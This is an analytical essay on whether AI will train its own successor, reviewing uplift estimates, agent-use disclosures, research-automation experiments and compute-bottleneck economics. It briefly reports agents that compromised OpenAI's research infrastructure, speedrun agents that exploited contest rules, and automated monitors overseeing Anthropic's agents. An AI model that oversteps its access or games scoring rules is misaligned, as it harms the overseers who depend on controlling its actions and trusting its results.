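The results below use *M* = 8. The middle row is the Cobb-Douglas case, the limit of the formula for *U* as σ approaches 1.

| How easily code replaces other work | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding now | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.8 |
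| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes because researchers shift their time between coding and other work. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they spend less time on it as coding gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code output requires an enormous gain per hour. A smaller gain is enough if code is a good substitute, because they then spend more time coding. Strict complements, which are needed in fixed proportions, cannot explain the eightfold rise, because researchers who had spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code.

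The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, the middle of that range, would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

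Kwa replies that wordiness cannot account for most of the rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and he does not think the newer models are much wordier. His reply addresses wordiness well, but it is weaker on whether the extra code is valuable, since people may merge increasingly marginal code as it gets easier to produce. Much of the code may also belong to products such as Claude Code and do little for research.

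The calculation also assumes that people divide their time to maximize research progress, but some may code more because AI has made it more fun. On the other hand, Kwa counts no help with reading, planning or analysis, so his figure is too low if AI speeds those up. His own central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he thinks internal data from Anthropic could settle several of the objections.

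An uplift above 2 in the second quarter is consistent with what Anthropic told the public in August. Under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, an uplift of 2.8 gives an acceleration of about 1.5.

### The trials with developers

METR also tried to measure the effect of AI by experiment. Between February and June 2025, it gave experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

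The slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's effect, because the developers used models from early 2025 and knew their projects so well that a model had little to add. Their error in estimating that effect matters more today: they overestimated it by a factor of nearly 1.5, even though they had just done the work. Kwa attributes part of the error to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, a problem Anthropic's staff do not have.

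In August 2025 METR began a second trial with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it broke down. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. METR could no longer reliably measure time for developers who ran several agents at once, because they worked on several tasks in the same hour.

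The missing tasks bias the result downwards. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI does four of them five times as fast and makes no difference to the other six. AI cuts the total from 10 hours to 6.8, a speed-up of nearly 1.5. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers will measure no effect. Becker and colleagues therefore think the second trial's data are unreliable and probably understate the benefit.

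A trial inside an AI company would face the same difficulty more severely, because researchers there rely more on AI. It would also have to stop some of them from using AI for months to find out whether the next model was worse. A company competing with others is unlikely to agree to that.

### Why the measures disagree

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 in the informal October polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Greenblatt's formula lets us compare this figure with the other estimates, and the table marks values computed with the formula as calculated.

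| Evidence from Anthropic | Period | Uplift | Acceleration from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | April 2026 | 4 | About 1.8 (calculated) |
| Kwa's estimate from merged code | April to June 2026 | 2.8 | About 1.5 (calculated) |
| Staff polls | October 2026 | 12 | About 2.9 (calculated) |
| METR's 1.9, with 80% due to AI | Year to October 2026 | Nearly 4 (calculated) | 1.7 |
| METR's 1.4, with 80% due to AI | Year to October 2026 | About 2 (calculated) | 1.3 |

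Apart from the October polls, these estimates are fairly close. They suggest that AI made researchers 2 to 4 times as fast on average over the year, and overall progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The formula is also uncertain. Cotra's version, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, gives an uplift of about 10.

The polls could be high because people exaggerate. Dividing 12 by the error in METR's first trial would give about 8, though there is no reason to expect the same error from different people using much better models. People can also answer honestly about a task and still overstate its worth. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken 12 hours by hand. She reports a twelvefold gain. But without AI she would never have made the chart, and if it saves her only two hours of other work, her real gain on that hour is twofold. Kwa calls these Cadillac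 tasks, a term from the economist Tom Cunningham. People do more of them as AI makes them faster.

Counts of code have a similar fault, because they include every chart of this kind. Benchmark trends avoid it, since unhelpful work does not improve the next model, but they respond late. A researcher who works faster in October produces ideas that go into training runs over the following months. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining take three to six months longer to show up than improvements in post-training. METR's slope therefore mostly reflects the help researchers had in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, when staff reported uplifts of 2 to 4.

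That delay makes it possible to check the October polls. If the true uplift that month was 8, Greenblatt's formula implies an acceleration of about 2.4, so the models Anthropic finishes in the first half of 2027 should gain about 37 AECI points a year, compared with 29 over the past year. If the gain is still 29, the poll estimates were probably too high, or researchers were producing ideas faster than the company could test them.

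## How much of the research AI can do without people

Even a twelvefold uplift only means people are working faster, while Clark's event requires research done without people. There is much less evidence about that kind of research. Most of that evidence comes from two September 2026 disclosures, in which OpenAI and Anthropic described what their agents do, and from a few experiments in which agents ran a research project themselves.

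### What OpenAI's agents do

According to figures OpenAI published on 6 September, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for each eight-hour day a person worked, roughly the equivalent of one agent running around the clock. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

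The figure measures time, not results, so an hour an agent wastes on a dead end counts as much as an hour it spends fixing a serious bug. Use was also very uneven among researchers, who here include everyone in the research organisation, even managers and people who build infrastructure. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A minority therefore probably accounts for much of the agents' time.

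The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. These rates exclude tasks with ambiguous outcomes, which are common in research. Researchers also chose which tasks to give agents, and had little reason to include ones they expected an agent to fail.

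Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at, say, 60% of all tasks of that length, they would have finished fewer than 30% without help. The share they could finish alone may be somewhat higher, since researchers sometimes step in only to save time or because they have changed their minds.

OpenAI sorted the text that agents produced into the six categories of Epoch AI's task list to see which activities they perform. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction". Counting text understates planning, because a decision that takes a team a month may fit on one page, while the resulting code runs to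 thousands of lines. However, OpenAI also says that its people still set the research priorities, which is consistent with the small share of planning in the count.

The same division appears outside AI companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

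At OpenAI, agents have largely replaced human help for researchers whose experiments won't run. Several teams held office hours for these problems, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers now ask these questions.

### Whether the "research intern" exists

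In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, according to its own measurements. The claim is plausible because OpenAI's definition only requires an intern to handle clearly specified work that people direct, including some tasks that take several days. Agents were succeeding more often on long tasks, and METR later found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a work week long. But the definition includes no success rate, so a system that only occasionally completed a three-day task could meet it.

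The goal may also have become easier. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of journalist Will Douglas Heaven's interview with Pachocki, describes an intern that can independently do tasks that would take a person a few days. An intern can work independently while under direction, for example by taking an assignment on Monday and returning with the result on Thursday. That independence is hard to reconcile with agents that needed an intervention in most of their successful tasks of a day or less.

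After a security incident, a company may want people to watch its AI agents even once the agents can do the research unaided. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

### What Anthropic counted as "led"

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* eleven days after OpenAI's report. Clark set the direction of the research, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. Anthropic graded its research and development work on the 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI had proposed in June.

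| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, occasional help, or a real speed-up of parts of the task | Under 10% |
| 3: collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | About 65% |
| 4: leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
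| 5: autonomous | The whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% |

Although Claude is said to have "led" a quarter of the research, a person still set each of these tasks and approved the result. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) adds that Claude led none of the work in February, but other accounts of the same data give a figure under 1%. Clark's event would require everything to reach level 5.

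An AI model graded the tasks, and Park lists an independent check of its grading among the things outsiders would need to verify the figure. The grader's accuracy matters because so much of the work was rated collaborative, just one level below "leads". If the model wrongly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as "leads", the true share would be about 19%. The February figure is evidence against an error that large, because the same model would probably have overrated some of that month's collaborative tasks too. The rise in the share is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

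The 26% may overstate Claude's part in making models more capable. In one week of July, safety research took 6% of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development, but 12% of the compute spent on AI-led work. Claude therefore led about twice as large a share of safety research as of other research, measured by compute. One week is a short sample, but it shows that Claude's share can differ widely between kinds of research.

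Anthropic has automated most of the routine supervision of its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on its most heavily used internal platform. Automated monitors covered all of their actions and blocked 0.002%, and people reviewed only about 50 cases a week. At level 4, people therefore mostly set tasks and judge results, and seldom watch each step.

### Experiments in which agents ran the research

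In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise a stronger one. The agents had to find a training method that recovered as much as possible of the gap in performance between a weak model and a strong one:

share of gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

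If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

According to a summary by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Clark adds that a researcher gave the agents a starting direction. The agents then designed every experiment themselves.

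This is the strongest published example of agents running a cycle of research, but the comparison with people is uneven. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. More seriously, the agents found methods that worked very well on the problem they could measure but did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

The most carefully documented attempt in 2026 to have agents improve language model training gave a much weaker result. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR's agents started from a program that took 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 chips for experiments. People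 supplied the goal, the starting program and the agents' tools. The software also had to prompt the agents to continue, because they often stopped early.

METR wanted to compare agents with people at the same cost, so it defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. From interviews with contestants, METR estimated that a 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. If *g*(*E*) is the agent's percentage gain after spending *E* dollars, the horizon is the amount *E*\* at which

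*g*(*E*\*) = *E*\* / 2,500

The agent is usually the better choice below that budget because it finds the easy improvements quickly, but it runs out of ideas sooner than people do, so people are usually the better choice above it.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 one of $2,300, corresponding to real gains of about 1.3% and 0.9%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no gains that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR compared these sums with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest and concluded that autonomous AI work had barely affected the contest's progress.

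The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best agents' ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to a few settings. It also found a faster way to load data, the change the maintainer liked best. Other changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached the target score, and the maintainer rejected them as too brittle.

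METR's result is a low estimate of what agents can do now. The agents' budget had to cover chips, which took up most of it, while the human estimate covers only labour. The Decoder also points out that METR left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which according to Anthropic wastes less effort on dead ends. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

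Neither experiment produced a better successor, even at small scale. The oversight agents found a training method. The speedrun agents got a small model to the same standard slightly sooner, so the finished model was no better than before. On PostTrainBench, agents did improve the models they trained, but those models were still far weaker than the agents. In a small version of Clark's event, a model would train another model that outperforms it. Clark expected a demonstration of that kind by 2027 or 2028.

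In both experiments, people also chose the problem and how to score it. Agents can now do much of the rest of the work, at least when someone has defined the score well. Whether they can also decide what is worth trying depends partly on their creativity, which Clark cited as his reason for giving 2027 only a 30% chance.

### From mathematical proofs to AI experiments

In May, Clark wrote that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, although he saw hints of creativity in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes solution that helped change Patel's mind is much stronger evidence of creativity. By ordinary standards, it is more impressive than "Move 37", which Clark thought AI had yet to surpass. But it does not show that AI can choose a good question, because people had posed the problem long before.

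Patel thinks AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does. A developer can give a model one permanent goal, such as reaching the same capability with less training compute. The model then has to choose what to try, as it does in a long proof. To solve a hard problem, it must abandon most approaches early and keep the few that deserve more work, a skill that is at least similar to research taste.

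Clark himself gave a reason for doubt when he wrote that mathematics and computer science could be "oddly amenable to AI-driven invention", and so might be exceptions. A useless training method can easily look good by luck, unlike a false proof, which won't pass a computer's check however many times a model tries.

GPT-5.5's 650 variants in the speedrun illustrate how easily random variation can look like an improvement. Suppose that none of them had made any difference, and that each measurement had a typical random error of 0.3%. The best of the 650 would still be expected to look about 0.9% faster, as much as the model's real gain. Repeating each promising run removes most of this error, and METR told its agents to do so. That is practical when a run takes a minute and a half, but not when it takes weeks on a large share of a company's chips.

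Cost also limits how far persistence can replace taste. If each idea has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *N* ideas works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If one idea in a thousand is good, a model that can test a thousand ideas has a 63% chance of finding at least one good one. If it can run only twenty full-scale tests, its chance is 2%, and it would need one good idea in twenty to get back to about 63%. Small experiments can improve the odds by filtering out bad ideas first, but the oversight agents' trouble with production models shows that a method that succeeds in a small experiment can work less well than expected at full scale.

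Results from a benchmark that allows few attempts give this worry some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If models' recent gains depend on trying many times and checking results easily, they should shrink when attempts are scarce. The evidence is limited because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI also suggests that companies may not have trained their models for conditions like these, in which case training could close the gap.

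The speedrun gives some evidence that models are getting better at judging noisy results. GPT-5 followed random variation for its whole run, while GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company, found real gains under the same rules. Nothing in METR's results suggests that this improvement must stop.

Anthropic has run a test that comes closer to measuring how well models choose experiments. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a poor detour, and asked models for the next step. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the person's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. With only 129 cases, each figure could be off by about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

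These were all moments when people had gone wrong, so the test can show that Claude would be a useful adviser but not that it could replace the researcher. Suppose researchers choose well 90% of the time. If Claude chose well in 64% of the cases they got wrong and 80% of the cases they got right, it would choose well 78% of the time overall, less often than the researchers. To match them, it would have to choose well in about 93% of the cases they got right. Progress in mathematics since May is a good reason to raise Clark's 30% estimate for 2027, because it weakens the doubt behind that estimate, but it is not evidence that Claude would reach 93%.

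## Limits from computing power and diminishing returns

Even a model that chose experiments as well as people do would need chips to run them, and every improvement it found would leave fewer easy ones to find. Economists study these two limits mainly to learn whether automated research could cause an intelligence explosion, which Clark's forecast does not require.

### How labour and compute combine

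In the standard model, research labour *L* and experimental compute *E* together produce research effort *F*. That effort raises algorithmic efficiency *A*, which doubles when a developer needs half the training compute for the same capability. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate of improvement as

increase in *A* per year = *θ* × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

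Here θ is a constant, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work (it is 1 if they never do). The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, the same effort always brings the same percentage gain, but if it is below 1, ideas get harder to find and each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

How far labour can replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Economists define it by what companies buy. If researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort is

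*F* = [½ × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × *E*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Suppose AI gives a company ten times the labour while its experimental compute stays fixed. In the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1, research effort rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If labour and compute are strict complements, effort does not rise at all once compute is the scarce input, because the extra researchers have no chips to test their ideas on.

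| How well labour replaces compute | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | An explosion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | φ above 1 |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2 | φ above 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2 | No limit | φ above 0.5 |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.3 | No limit | φ above 0 |

The last column applies Whitfill and Wu's conditions with λ set to 1 and chips held fixed. They consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant team of human researchers was enough to cause an explosion. Whenever σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, but the limit can be high. At σ = 0.8, it is 16 times the original effort, which would allow a very large speed-up before progress stalled.

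### When progress sustains itself

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, economists at METR, worked with seven colleagues on a condition that does not require anyone to know σ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or chips. In the version they calibrate, this happens when

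return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is how much steady growth in efficiency each 1% of growth in research effort can sustain. They set it at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They set the last term at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

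Nobody has measured the middle term well. If each extra point on the index raised research effort by 10%, a 1% gain in efficiency would raise effort by only 0.65%. That is too little to offset the extra difficulty of the next gain, so progress would slow unless people or chips were added. If each point raised effort by 20%, the same gain would raise effort by 1.3%, and progress would speed up. The break-even value is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

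Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. They take the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's April staff survey and spread it over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it covers only labour. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, which is about 4% per point.

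The break-even value is uncertain too. By Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, better methods added about 7 points a year (6.5 × ln 3). But Anthropic's models were gaining about 15 points a year before October 2025, and *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. If that share applies to Anthropic's gains, algorithms added 9 to 12 points a year, and the break-even value would fall to between 12% and 9%. At 9%, the loop would already be self-sustaining if the fourfold uplift were real and applied to research effort as a whole.

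Cunningham and colleagues think the effort gained per point has been rising. Anthropic's staff polls show little sign of this. Reported uplift tripled from 4 to 12 between April and October 2026, but at METR's estimated pace the company's models also gained about 14 or 15 points in those six months. If Anthropic's index and the public one use similar units, reported uplift grew by roughly 8% per point.

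An acceleration can also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels that already use half of a chip's capacity, so perfect kernels could only double the speed. Progress also stalls when AI improves just one of two processes that training needs. If each uses half the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by half, and then the gains stop until AI can improve the other.

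Whitfill and Cunningham describe their calibration as "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They considered possible shortages of data, training compute, experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these shortages and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their September calculation therefore gives a modest reason to doubt that an explosion had begun, and very little information about 2028.

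### Opposite estimates of substitution

Whitfill and Wu made the most direct attempt to measure σ. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each company's compute per employee with the cost of staff relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per person. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ at 2.58, a value that implies labour and compute are good substitutes.

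They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models grow, so the second version counts the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not switch from experiments to staff. With this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

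The same 27 observations therefore support both the conclusion that a limited supply of chips would not prevent an explosion and the conclusion that it would stop one almost at once. Neither estimate is reliable. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. The error would not matter if the true ratio was different but constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure. The first estimate also fell below the dividing line of 1, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

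Other researchers assume σ = 1 and estimate the weight on labour. If a company minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a weight of 0.7 for cognitive labour, because labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending in data from the US National Science Foundation. Ten times the labour would then give 5 times the effort. But that figure covers all kinds of research, and AI research uses an unusual amount of equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With that weight, ten times the labour would give only 2.2 times the effort.

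METR's findings at Anthropic offer another, indirect test of σ. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. If methods supply two thirds of ordinary progress, doubling that part raises the overall pace by a factor of at most 1.67. METR's central estimate implies that AI alone had already raised it by a factor of 1.7. So either labour replaces compute better than σ = 0.5 allows, or labour carries more than half the weight, or Anthropic gave its researchers extra chips, or METR's estimate is too high. The low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, is consistent with σ = 0.5. The central estimate is hard to reconcile with labour and compute being near-strict complements, though I would not call this a measurement of σ.

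### Where recent progress came from

If most progress came from larger training runs, automated researchers could do little without more chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two sources. They first compared models of different sizes within the same family, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, whose members share data and methods. This showed how much capability rises with training compute alone, and they credited the rest of the rise at the frontier to better methods:

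yearly efficiency gain = e^(yearly gain at fixed compute ÷ gain per unit of log compute) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better methods supplied a little over half of that rise. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the model family, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, and all the families they used were old open models from one company.

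In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He wrote that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

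Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs and believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Other companies may therefore need larger runs. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes, but it covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more.

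If one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a million of them would complete 10^26 operations in about three days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. Much of that capacity serves customers, but even 100,000 H100s could finish a run of this size in about a month at that rate.

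Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Finding better methods therefore depends partly on chips. Kaplan's evidence weakens the claim that successors need ever larger training runs, but it does not show that a company could find better methods with few experiments.

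Some methods also work well only at large scale. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example of a network design that saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. Past estimates of efficiency gains may include such improvements, which would shrink if training runs stopped growing. In another invented example, a company measures a threefold yearly gain but would have measured only a 2.5-fold gain had it tested the new methods at the previous year's scale. Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small.

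Cunningham and colleagues take the problem more seriously, citing estimates that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They suggest the gap may exist because companies expected more chips every year and had little incentive to look for methods that suit small runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might therefore find more such methods.

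Anthropic's latest scores showed no sign of either limit. 机器之心 lists three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, with AECI scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Scores rose 10.5 points in about three months, compared with about 7 at a rate of 29 points a year. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they fit METR's view that no bottleneck was about to stop the acceleration.

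### What one successor would need

Training a single better successor requires only that AI do the work people do now, whereas an explosion requires research effort to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose a thousand researchers with a fixed stock of chips can produce a better model in six months. If AI labour of equal quality replaces them and uses the same chips, the next model also takes six months. This holds for every value of σ, because neither the labour input nor the computing power has changed.

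Running AI researchers takes chips away from experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but the share itself is not public. If AI researchers used a fifth of the chips that had been running experiments, research effort would fall by 20% under strict complements and by about 11% under equal-weight Cobb-Douglas. Poor research taste could slow research more, because a model whose experiments succeeded half as often as people's would need about twice as many. Both effects would delay a successor by months, which could matter near a deadline, but neither makes a successor impossible.

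Ideas also become harder to find, which has a similar effect. With a return to research of 1 and no duplicated work, effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep the pace steady. If efficiency triples in each of 2027 and 2028, a team with today's labour and chips would need nine times as long to make the same percentage gain by the end of 2028. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 11-fold in two years. The leading companies can also take a larger share of that stock, since the three that Epoch AI counted had less than a quarter of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

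That growth could slow. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But the successor does not have to be much better than its predecessor to count. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a 3× compute multiplier adds about 0.18 units, or four months of ordinary progress, without more training compute.

Agents have not yet found improvements of that size on their own. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples, or easy improvements, and leaves the rest to people. Agents in METR's speedrun test fit this description, since their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Running more copies of the same model mostly finds the easy improvements sooner, but a better model may find harder ones.

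*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency from capability in its equations. Greater efficiency gives more AI labour for the same compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Clark's event requires that share to reach zero, which greater efficiency alone cannot achieve.

Limits on compute affect Clark's date mainly by changing how long it takes to build a capable enough model. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, the compounding Cotra describes should weaken, and the 2027 forecasts that depend on it become less likely to come true. Steady progress could still produce such a model by the end of 2028, so these limits are a better reason to lower Clark's 30% for 2027 than his 60% for 2028.

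## What would count as a model training its successor

Whether 60% is too high also depends on which of Clark's descriptions of the event one uses. He begins with a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" and ends with a frontier model "able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". He also expects an actual example of end-to-end training, probably below the frontier at first.

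Any of these claims could be true while another was false. A system meets the opening wording once informed people can reasonably believe it would succeed, even if its first attempt would fail. The closing wording requires a model to actually be able to do the job, but the job is smaller, because building a model also includes the research needed to decide how to train it. A frontier model might be able to train a successor from people's plans without being able to build one.

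An actual example requires a model to train its successor, not just be able to. A small open model could provide one in 2027 when no frontier model could do the same. A frontier model's owner might also never let it try. This is realistic because, under OpenAI's safety policy, the company is supposed to halt further development if a model can fully automate AI research, until it has defined suitable safeguards, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

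A month after his forecast, Clark co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic describes a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This description is stricter than the closing wording of his forecast because it includes designing the successor.

### The disputed words

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sorts research on self-improvement by what improves and who drives the improvement. In Clark's forecast, "successor" and the implied "better" concern what improves, "train" and "autonomously" concern who drives it, and "frontier" concerns both.

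A model that leads the field when it begins a six-month job may be well behind when it finishes, so it is fairest to judge whether the trainer is a frontier model at the start of the job. Whoever sets the criteria must also decide how close to the lead the trainer has to be, which is difficult when companies have unreleased models that outsiders cannot rank.

"Train" could mean running a recipe that people wrote or inventing a new one. *AI for AI 1* (2024), a question on the prediction market Manifold, tried to draw a similar line for "intern-level" engineering. Its author expected an AI at that level to try different settings on an existing model and compare known algorithms, but not to invent algorithms, write fast low-level code or manage complicated training across many chips. Models have since become good at low-level code, so only inventing algorithms and managing complicated training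 still distinguish hard work from routine work.

Requiring an invention on the scale of the transformer would be an unfair test of Clark's forecast, since he argues that most progress comes from adjusting and repairing known methods. Human researchers also start from their company's existing training recipe. But a model that only launches a finished plan has done none of the research. A reasonable rule is to let the model start with everything the company knows but require it to make the research decisions itself.

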